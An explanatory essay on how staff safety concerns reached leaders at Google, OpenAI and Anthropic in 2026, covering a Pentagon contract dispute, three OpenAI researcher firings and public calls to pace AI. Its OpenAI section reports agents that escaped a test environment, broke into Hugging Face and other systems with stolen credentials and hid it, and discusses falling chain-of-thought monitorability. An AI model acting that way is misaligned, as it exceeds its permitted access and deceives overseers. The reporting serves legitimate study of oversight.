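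On 9 February Turner messaged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had condemned one of the killings on social media. Dean suggested that he email Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the heads of DeepMind and Google Cloud, Demis Hassabis and Thomas Kurian. Turner emailed all three, asking Google to stop working with the department, including through other contractors. None replied. The email was about immigration enforcement, so their silence doesn't show that they ignored his later objections to the Pentagon contract.

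Dean had redirected Turner to the executives rather than relaying his concern. Turner mentioned in the email that Dean considered writing to them a reasonable next step, so they knew that Dean had heard the concern but not whether he shared it. A short note from Dean would have been harder to leave unanswered. Dean may have spoken to them separately, but Turner doesn't say so.

### The petition to Dean and the court brief

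By late February the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, and had threatened to punish Anthropic for insisting on limits. On 26 February Turner urged colleagues in DeepMind's discussion channel to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He knew some senior people read the channel, and he used it to make arguments he thought would seem presumptuous in a direct message. He also noted who had reacted and privately invited them to sign a petition.

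The petition asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that allowed surveillance of American citizens or autonomous weapons without human oversight. Turner says that about 250 colleagues signed within a day or two. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* cites a New York Times count of more than 100, which may date from earlier in the drive. Many signers opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone, wherever they lived, but before any manager saw the petition, they had limited the request to Americans to improve its chances. Turner later regretted that decision.

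Turner wanted Dean to know he would not be acting alone, and says several senior employees had privately signalled that they would back him. The petition also showed Dean that many people shared the worry, which a message from Turner alone could not have done.

He also looked for support outside Google. At a Paris conference on 25 February, he asked Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher and long-standing campaigner against autonomous weapons, to speak out. Russell told the closing session that the association behind the conference would probably poll its members on a statement defending Anthropic's right to refuse. According to Turner, the association neither held the poll nor issued the statement, and its interim director gave him several reasons, including the time it would take to draft a statement.

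Dean did take a public position on 9 March, when he signed an amicus brief (outside advice to a court) supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner had approached him about it with an organiser's encouragement. Signing broke with Google's silence on the dispute, and may have had some effect. Turner quotes a New York Times report from 18 March in which a former official said that Google employees' part in the brief had added to some officials' doubts about the company. These officials worried that Google might agree to a deal and then back out, as it had done with a military contract in 2018. But according to the same report, their doubts were partly about the 2018 episode, and Google signed the Pentagon contract less than six weeks later.

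### "Leadership cares about these issues, too"

Throughout March, senior managers told Turner not to worry. They said Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign a contract allowing all lawful uses. He disagreed and circulated a memo explaining why he expected Google to give in. He pointed to its government business, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of complying with official requests when less was at stake. As far as he could tell, the memo persuaded none of the managers.

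A manager who believes that leaders already share a concern has little reason to raise it with them. The employee also has less reason to press, because pressing looks like distrust. The managers may well have been sincere. According to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), organisers of a later staff letter said Google had proposed contract wording to prevent domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Managers who knew of this proposal could reasonably have expected Google to insist on it.

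But they were making a promise for people who had not made it. It would have been more useful to tell Turner which terms Google would refuse and who would inform staff if that changed. He could then have checked the promise against the negotiations, or at least known whom to ask.

### The proposal and the policy team

Turner spent vacation days writing a 25-page proposal with contract wording and an oversight system. On 17 March he had lunch with Dean and suggested that Dean lead the new review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner reveals nothing else about the conversation. After trying for about a week to send the proposal up through managers, Turner messaged Hassabis directly.

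| When | What Turner did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Messaged Hassabis about the proposal | Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it |
| Soon afterwards | Sent it to both of them | Neither replied |
| A few days later | Reminded them | One referred him to members of their team |
| About a week later | Spoke to those team members | They seemed excited, but said he would not hear back for months |
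| After that conversation | Returned to the senior staff | One asked him for updates as the situation developed |
| A few days later | Asked them to decide either way whether Hassabis should see it again, and offered to fly to London to answer questions | Neither replied |
| 27 April | | Google signed the contract |

Turner's shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, describes the team members' work as an initial review by relatively junior staff. The senior staff never gave Turner an assessment. They may have given one to Hassabis without telling Turner, who accepts that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about.

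In his reply, Hassabis asked for an evaluation, which gave the proposal some standing, but Turner mentions no deadline or instruction to report back. The policy staff could therefore treat it as ordinary policy work, which can reasonably take a few months because a new review body needs a budget, staff and the agreement of several departments. The contract was moving faster. Turner warned the policy staff that the Pentagon had given AI contractors until 8 July to accept its terms, and Google signed ten weeks before that date.

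Nobody in this account told Turner that his proposal was a bad idea. A refusal in the first week of April would have left him three weeks to revise the proposal, find another sponsor or give up. He kept returning to the same people with the same request, as Kassing's respondents did with supervisors who stalled.

### What the review body would have done

Turner later published *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a generic version of the proposal for any company that sells AI to governments. It may differ in detail from the version he sent to Hassabis. It has two main rules. The company's AI must not help select and attack targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each attack. Governments also must not use it to build profiles of individuals from bulk data unless they have already identified those people as subjects of investigation for specific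 reasons, with some exceptions for war zones.

The company's chief scientist would appoint a body of seven senior staff to check contracts against these rules. At least four would come from AI research and two from teams that work on defence or public-sector contracts, and one would be an outside specialist in a field such as the law of war.

The body would have ten business days, extendable by ten more, to reach a finding on a contract that might involve targeting or surveillance. If it found that the contract broke a rule, it would tell the chief scientist within two business days. The contract could not go ahead until the chief scientist or the chief executive had either started to correct the problem or explained in writing why the company would proceed anyway. The body could then reply and maintain its objection.

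Leaders would keep the final decision, but staff who work on AI would receive an annual report stating how many times leaders had overruled the body, whether the chief scientist or the chief executive had done so, and whether the body still disagreed. The findings and the leaders' reasons would stay confidential. If at least six of the seven members still objected, or five in a case about weapons, the matter would go to a committee of the company's board, which would not have to act. Turner had included the referral to the board partly as something he could give up in negotiations.

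Any employee working on AI could report a suspected violation, anonymously if they wished, and the body's staff would assess it within ten business days. Employees assigned to a government project could ask whether it complied with the rules. If leaders had overruled a finding that the project broke them, the company could not require those employees to keep working on it. To dissolve the body, leaders would have to give 30 days' notice and disclose its unresolved findings to employees.

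Google's April contract would almost certainly have failed such a review. Turner's rules bar a company from accepting "all lawful use" as its standard and from supplying AI for targeting or surveillance on isolated networks that it can't monitor. Pichai could still have signed the contract by giving his reasons in writing. Most staff might have learned of the override only from the next yearly report, without being told which contract it concerned. However, the review body would have created a duty to answer within days, which the policy team did not have when it received Turner's own proposal.

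The design relies heavily on the chief scientist, who would choose the members and could remove any of them by giving a written explanation. Turner knew this and was counting on Dean. Under Turner's proposal, the body's chair would take over appointments if the chief scientist left. That clause would have mattered within months, because Dean left Google in August, but it could not have helped if the chief scientist had never set up the body.

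### The contract and the letter to Pichai

On the day Google signed, employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. AFP reported that more than 600 had signed it, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. They argued that nobody at Google could see how the Pentagon used Gemini on classified networks, so limits in a contract would be unenforceable. Turner signed the letter, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit.

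Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that Monday, which left Pichai hours at most to consider the letter. Google said it had amended an existing Pentagon contract. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

The contract allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. It also says the Pentagon "should not" use the system for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human control. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters if the government asks, and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie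 Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, who thought OpenAI's Pentagon contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance that Google's lacked. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

Google defended the deal. In a memo to staff the next day, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, argued that working with governments on national security would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company's memo on the subject did not explicitly acknowledge the contract and that many colleagues still didn't know about it. René Mayrhofer, a Google security director who resigned over the company's military work, similarly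 complained that nobody inside the company was debating it or communicating about it (Business Today, 2026).

Organisers of the April letter took inspiration from the successful 2018 protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

| Action | Recipient | Google signers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven petition, 2018 | Google's management | About 4,000 | Google let the contract expire |
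| DeepMind petition, February 2026 | Jeff Dean | About 250, by Turner's count | Dean signed the court brief |
| Joint letter with OpenAI staff, February 2026 | Leaders of both companies | More than 160 in its first days | Both companies signed Pentagon contracts |
| Letter on classified work, April 2026 | Sundar Pichai | More than 600, later about 1,000 | Google signed the same day |

The figures for the joint letter come from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), which also gave the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as nearly 200,000. Even 1,000 signatures would be only about 0.5% of that workforce. The share among people who build Gemini was probably much higher.

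Current and former employees told Nolan that staff had much less influence than in 2018. Layoffs had made them easier to replace, and companies hoped that AI might replace some engineers. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. The Next Web reported that about a third of the April letter's signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

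Google's position had also changed. Maven was worth only a few million dollars, and Google could drop it without much risk. By 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, so Google would have lost business by refusing, and the Pentagon would still have had an AI model. The government had also shown with Anthropic that it would punish a company for refusing. Because so much else differed, comparing the two protests can't show how much the smaller number of signatures mattered.

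Unlike Turner's proposal, the April letter did not have to go through anyone else to reach Pichai. He could read the evidence and the request in the signers' own words, along with hundreds of their names, when he needed them. He had no duty to answer, and Google signed the contract anyway. A better route upward would not have helped if Pichai had already heard and rejected these arguments. After the signing, some DeepMind staff turned to a union, which one employee told Fortune (2026) might help leaders "grow a spine".

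### Hassabis's case for a seat at the table

Hassabis had thought about formal oversight long before Turner's message. When he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that the military would not use its technology. He later tried to give DeepMind a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, but according to Turner, Pichai refused.

In remarks that Turner quotes, Hassabis told his biographer that he had stopped believing in such structures. He said a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the ...". He also thought that people who set firm limits years in advance will probably set them in the wrong places. He thought it was better to earn Google's trust by working closely with its leaders, because someone involved in their discussions can help decide safety questions as they come up.

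OpenAI's crisis in 2023 lends this some support, since its board dismissed Altman but could not keep him out for a week. Hassabis also had reasons to favour military work. He said in an interview that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not win out, and that DeepMind needed to work with governments. He insisted that its principles had not changed, since the test had always been whether benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Turner replied that Google's 2018 principles had ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance altogether, and that Hassabis had co-written the February 2025 announcement that removed those bans.

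Turner's main objection to the seat-at-the-table argument is that the person in the seat faces the same pressure as a board would, with shares in the company and friendships to protect, but doesn't have to disclose anything. Staff can't tell whether Hassabis argued for stricter terms and lost or never raised the matter. A yearly count of overrides would at least have shown them whether leaders had gone against a formal finding. Hassabis could also have kept his seat alongside a review body, so his argument is a better reason to doubt that such a body would be enough than to do without one.

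Google's internal reviews could still stop some military work. On 11 February the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after its proposal had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records of an ethics review before the decision, though Google's official reason was a lack of resources. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective. The withdrawal came two weeks before Turner's campaign against the Pentagon deal, so he can't have caused it.

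Turner gave Google credit for this review. The reviewers knew that the technology would control drones, but a contract for any lawful purpose gives reviewers no specific use to examine, and on a classified network they may never learn how the technology is used.

### What support from Dean or Hassabis could have changed

Dean publicly endorsed the concern. He had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, repeated it on social media and signed the brief for Anthropic. Turner wanted Dean to tell Pichai that he would leave if Google signed the contract, but there is no public record of Dean endorsing that step. Turner is "comfortable guessing" that Dean never made this threat, because Turner would otherwise expect the contract to contain at least some binding limits.

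That inference depends on how well a threat would have worked. Suppose that, before seeing the contract, someone thought there was a 50% chance that Dean had threatened to leave and a 5% chance that Google would secure binding limits without a threat. If a threat would have raised the chance of binding limits to 90%, their absence lowers the probability that Dean threatened to leave to about 10%. If a threat would have raised it to only 30%, that probability falls only to 42%, and the contract is weak evidence of what Dean did.

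Turner believed that Dean could have stopped the deal. Dean's departure offers some evidence that he had bargaining power. On 5 August news broke that he and three senior colleagues were leaving to found a start-up, and Turner quotes a report that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them. But Pichai might have offered Dean a great deal to stay and still refused to defy the Pentagon. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed terms, so a threat from Dean could have worked only if Google had been willing to walk away from the deal.

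Turner wrote that Dean had kept his pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the contract. Dean reportedly left for the fun and freedom of a start-up. On the same day, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

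Hassabis could have changed how the proposal was handled more easily than he could have changed the contract. He favoured working with governments and may have disagreed with much of what Turner wrote, in which case he would not have endorsed it. But he could still have asked the two policy staff to send him their verdict by 15 April and copy Turner. If they had recommended against the proposal, Turner would have had their reasons 12 days before Google signed.

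## The dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI, 2026

Unlike Turner, who chose to leave Google, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni lost their jobs at OpenAI around the start of October 2026. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing the work OpenAI had hired them for, and Balesni adds that senior people knew about his part of it and supported it. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. The case is relevant here because Balesni was relying on support from above that, as far as outsiders can tell, nobody had written down.

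### The Hugging Face intrusion and the outside investigators

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a testing environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers for information they needed to finish a task. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents also broke into other companies' systems and tried to hide what they had done.

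OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine its internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. The two groups published a detailed report in late August but called their investigation "brief". Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. On 12 September Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access.

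An outside investigation gives a concern another way to reach directors. If an employee explains a problem to METR, it may appear in a report that directors can read without a manager summarising it first. But METR relies on insiders to explain what it is looking at. An employee who isn't sure what she may tell METR will probably tell it less, so evidence can be missing from the report.

The three also worried about being unable to monitor new models. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought, and researchers read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. This helps only while the text reflects how the model reaches its answer. Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's Astra models. The company shelved one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. Balesni was trying to get several AI companies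 to commit to keeping their models monitorable. On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about security concerns over a technique used in Astra, and suspicion about who had leaked the story later became part of the dispute.

### Two accounts of the firings

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI told reporters that the three had handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work depends on. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI later described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations and did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. NPR paraphrased OpenAI as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" the employees' work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work was part of the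 complaint, though OpenAI did not say so directly.

On 8 October the three published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each posted a shorter account on social media. OpenAI responded the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News reported that OpenAI said in the same statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

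| Employee | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which message was at fault |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from what he sent |
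| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | An executive had delegated access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked |

Wang gives the most specific account. She says messages from both inboxes appeared together, with nothing to show who each was for. According to her, she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

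Korbak and colleagues also deny that they were the source for The Information. They argue that the article damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits on models that nobody can monitor. They had heard a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo, but say that nobody ever put the allegation to them.

Outsiders can check very little of this. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, and Korbak says he received nothing in writing. METR declined to comment to NPR, and the three researchers did not respond to NPR's interview requests. Someone with access to OpenAI's systems could test parts of the story quickly, since IT departments normally keep records of requests like Wang's. Korbak's messages to METR should exist at both ends, so METR could confirm what he sent, though it may not know whether he had permission to send it.

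The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The three researchers do not claim that every step they took complied with a written rule. They write that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time" and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. OpenAI calls its policies clear. A company can have a clear general rule about confidential information but no settled rule for a new kind of investigation. An employee whose job is to explain the incident to outsiders might then break the general rule by doing something that the investigation's rules, once written, would have allowed.

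Other explanations also fit. OpenAI may have evidence of something much more serious that it won't publish, since employers often keep such findings confidential. Or it may have used small lapses as an excuse. Balesni called the firing "pretextual" and thought the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

### What Balesni's superiors knew

According to Korbak and colleagues, Balesni did his work with other companies "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". He had "the understanding that senior members of OpenAI were supportive", and he checked in with his reporting line throughout. If that is accurate, board members and executives knew about his work before OpenAI fired him for how he did it.

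The passage leaves out who these senior people were, when they spoke to Balesni and what they said. It is also unclear whether "the understanding" came from a plain statement of support or whether he inferred it from several friendly conversations. OpenAI's directors seem to have misjudged Murati's support in a similar way in 2023.

Even a plain statement of support might have given Balesni less permission than he needed. An executive could tell him that AI companies should agree to keep their models' reasoning readable without agreeing that he could send a rival company two pages about how OpenAI's next model works. She might not know that the two pages exist.

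Private support of this kind is easy to withdraw because there is no formal endorsement to retract. An executive who encouraged the work in August can say in October that she had only been listening, and may sincerely remember it that way. An investigator reviewing the files would find what Balesni sent to outsiders but no record of the conversation that made him think it was acceptable. The executive risks very little by encouraging the work privately, while the employee acts on that encouragement under his own name.

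No director or executive appears to have publicly confirmed or denied Balesni's account. Their silence is weak evidence, since people bound by confidentiality would probably keep quiet whether or not they had supported him.

OpenAI can make a good argument that a manager's knowledge does not amount to permission. The manager may have no authority to waive a rule about confidential information. He may have heard only a summary ("still talking to the other labs, going well") and had no reason to ask what was attached to the emails. A single director usually can't authorise a disclosure for the company either. Nearly everyone at OpenAI supports safety in general, so if senior sympathy for the goal were enough, anyone working on safety could decide alone which secrets to share. Balesni was also dealing with OpenAI's competitors, and a careless disclosure to them does the most commercial damage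 and can't be undone.

But if the managers above him heard regular updates and never objected, that bears on what the punishment should have been, even if he broke a rule. An employee in that position has reason to think his conduct is allowed, and a fair employer would normally correct him before dismissing him. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if it had warned him beforehand. The letter mentions no warnings, and says that conduct considered normal a month earlier had become grounds for sudden dismissal.

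A short written exchange would have protected both sides. Balesni could have written, "On Tuesday I plan to send the attached two pages to contacts at three other companies. Can you approve this, and if not, who can?" He would then have had either permission from someone who had seen the document or a refusal in time to stop. The letter does not describe his check-ins in detail, so he may have sent messages like this.

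Korbak could not have cleared each reply in advance, because he was answering investigators' questions all day. He needed a rule from the start about what he could share, for example any log from the incident but nothing about the design of unreleased models. OpenAI could then have pointed to that rule, and Korbak would have known what it allowed.

### Why they wrote to three oversight bodies

Korbak says that the head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The three could no longer raise concerns through management, and their former colleagues may now be less willing to do so.

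They addressed their letter instead to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, because these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The three bodies have very different powers.

The committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, is the strongest of them. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist whose oversight role was a key part of the agreements that California and Delaware made with OpenAI in 2025. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of the company, told Fortune (2025) that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it "is actually able to hire staff and play a robust role". Without staff, the committee would have to ask the managers who dismissed the three researchers why they had done so.

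The committee had also just gained Paul Christiano, who shared some of the researchers' worries. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and joined the Foundation's board in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He stressed that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

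The Safety Advisory Group is a weaker choice for a complaint about management, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members. But the researchers' request about monitorability falls within the group's ordinary work. OpenAI does not appear to have described the Mission Advisory Council publicly, so outsiders can't tell who sits on it or what it can do.

Writing to all three made it harder for any one of them to suppress the letter, but it also let each assume that another would reply. Publishing it added pressure, but perhaps made a frank answer less likely, since any response from the committee might have become public too.

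The three had little left to lose by writing to directors. Current OpenAI employees may remember Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher the company fired in 2024. By his account, OpenAI reprimanded him for giving the board a memo about the company's poor security, and later fired him for leaking information he considered harmless.

Korbak and colleagues made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors, and should not use the firings as a reason to end or narrow its work with METR.
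- OpenAI and other leading companies should not go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor, as long as they rely on monitoring for safety.
- OpenAI should publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and should set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

They also asked the recipients to share the letter widely inside OpenAI. No manager had summarised it, so the requests arrived in the researchers' own words and under their own names. The researchers attached no documents and gave no date for a reply. They did not ask to return to their jobs or ask anyone to review their dismissal. This kept the safety requests separate from a personal grievance, but it also meant that the committee could grant everything in the letter without finding out why OpenAI had fired them.

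OpenAI gave NPR a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on 7 October, "strongly" agreeing with the letter's recommendations. The three researchers made the letter public the next day, so at least some managers had evidently seen it already. In a public statement on 9 October, OpenAI repeated the agreement and said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

OpenAI thus endorsed the researchers' recommendations but rejected their account of their dismissal. This was a much warmer response than Turner received at Google, but agreeing was easy. Staff will be able to judge the response by whether auditors get the access Altman promised and whether the company publishes rules for talking to them. The second recommendation is harder to check, because only insiders can see how monitorable an unreleased model is.

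None of the three bodies appears to have replied publicly, though they may have answered in private or questioned management without telling the researchers. Two weeks after the letter, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* still described the dispute in the terms both sides had used on 8 and 9 October.

### Whether the firings have silenced other staff

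Korbak and colleagues wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. In a social media post quoted by NPR, Wang told OpenAI's staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

Their claim is plausible, since some employees interviewed by Milliken and colleagues had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. But the public evidence that this has happened at OpenAI comes almost entirely from the three researchers, who no longer work there and have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal. They may well have heard from worried friends inside, but the letter does not quote any of them or give an example of a concern that somebody has since held back. Forlini noted signs of continuing controversy among staff, which suggests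 that people were at least still arguing about the firings.

OpenAI's main reassurance was the memo, in which the research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Staff had no way to check this. Employees who know only that three colleagues mishandled "sensitive information", and not which rule they broke, have to guess what to avoid, and the safest course is to say less to everyone. A company that wants to deter leaks may welcome some of that caution, but it can't easily limit the caution to leaks, especially when staff have already read press reports that the security team used ChatGPT to search their messages for leakers.

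Publishing the details of each case might be unfair to the three researchers and reveal the information OpenAI wants to protect. OpenAI could instead publish worked examples of what staff may share with evaluators: an engineer may show METR the logs of an incident, must ask before describing an unreleased model, and may always tell an evaluator that there is something she can't discuss. These would reassure staff more than another statement about openness, without requiring OpenAI to discuss anyone's dismissal.

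The number of concerns staff raise would be a poor test of whether they have become more fearful, because it also depends on how many problems they notice. Suppose they notice 50 problems in one quarter and report 30, then report only 20 in the next. If they noticed 50 again, the share they report has fallen from 60% to 40%. If they noticed only 33, they are about as willing to speak as before, and the number of reports fell because there were fewer problems to report.

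A better test would be to take problems found in some other way, such as by METR or an automated monitor, and count how many an employee had already reported. This would need many cases. If 20 such problems were found before the firings and 20 after, and staff had already reported 12 of the first group and 8 of the second, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

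Surveys could help sooner. The AI Whistleblower Initiative was already inviting OpenAI staff to answer an anonymous questionnaire in June, so it could compare answers from before and after 1 October if enough people name their employer. The outside evaluators could also record how often OpenAI employees decline to answer a question or ask for a lawyer to sit in. Petitions offer a rougher comparison. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in the most advanced AI, which used the word "pacing", a term Wang had coined. If far fewer employees signed a similar letter today, fear could be one reason, but some of the July signers may have changed their minds or left.

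## Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026: concerns that leaders shared in public

Balesni believed he had private support at OpenAI. In the same year, some of the most senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly agreed with safety concerns under their own names. These events give some idea of how much changes when leaders back a concern instead of just passing it on.

### A request addressed to Washington

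On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then move faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work.

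The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day, and the *Pacing the Frontier* website later listed 1,386. Signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement. Because Amodei had signed, Anthropic employees had little reason to fear that signing would look disloyal. By contrast, about a third of the signers of Google's April letter on classified work withheld their names.

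The statement does not commit any signer's company to anything. Stan pointed out that it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, only to make sure that slowing down is possible later. Amodei could postpone a training run at Anthropic, but here he was asking someone else to act. The signers explained that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in a comment beside his signature, writing that he would like AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

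A researcher at OpenAI could cite Pachocki's signature as evidence that he took the danger seriously, but not as evidence that he would support delaying a particular model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that on 28 August, a month after endorsing the statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The statement contained no promises, so OpenAI did not break one by doing this.

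### Coxon's resignation and the replies

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the initial stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but had not called it fake. Coxon also thought that private companies should not decide alone to build such systems.

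Press accounts of the resignation don't mention a complaint to a manager or executive, so it is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic had a chance to answer him first. He told Mills (2026), in an interview for *Scoop*, that he had been there for only four months and had not seen the company compromise safety. He feared that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process", a worry that a manager can't settle by ordering a larger test.

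Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, which answered a common suspicion that warnings from AI insiders are a form of advertising. He still held shares in OpenAI.

Two Anthropic team leaders publicly agreed with parts of what he had written. Evan Hubinger leads the company's alignment science, which is research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Samuel Marks, who was posting in a personal capacity, leads its Cognitive Oversight team. Pachocki had written about similar risks two days before Coxon resigned. The table compares their views of the danger with the action each supported, as Nolan and Stanciuc reported them.

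| Person | View of the danger | Action supported |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Left the industry, and urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Coxon is correct, and the chance is above 10% within a decade | None reported; he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" |
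| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Developers believe AI could cause extinction, and have no reliable way to align it | None reported |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Racing towards AI that builds improved versions of itself is risky | Voluntary steps by companies to slow down, and binding rules for all of them |

Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. He endorsed Coxon's diagnosis, but not Coxon's decision to leave or Coxon's view that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

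Hubinger's two views don't contradict each other. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley used rough numbers to explain why Anthropic might refuse to stop alone. He supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops the most advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stopped and a rival took its place, the chance of disaster would double from 20% to 40%.

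The conclusion depends on the gap between those two numbers. If Anthropic is no more careful than its rivals, staying in the race gains nothing. If its presence makes rivals hurry, they might do better than 60% without it, which also weakens the case for staying. Coxon told Mills that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and helped to justify pushing ahead. To win this argument, he would have had to convince Hubinger and Marks that Anthropic's part in the race made things worse, since they already agreed that AI was dangerous.

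Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. It had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Four days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he had been convinced by AI beginning to speed up its own development that summer and by OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, although the timing makes his call look like a reply to Coxon.

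Amodei took his essay's central phrase from the July statement and linked to it, so the staff campaign had some influence on what he wrote. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, without waiting for its rivals to do so.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

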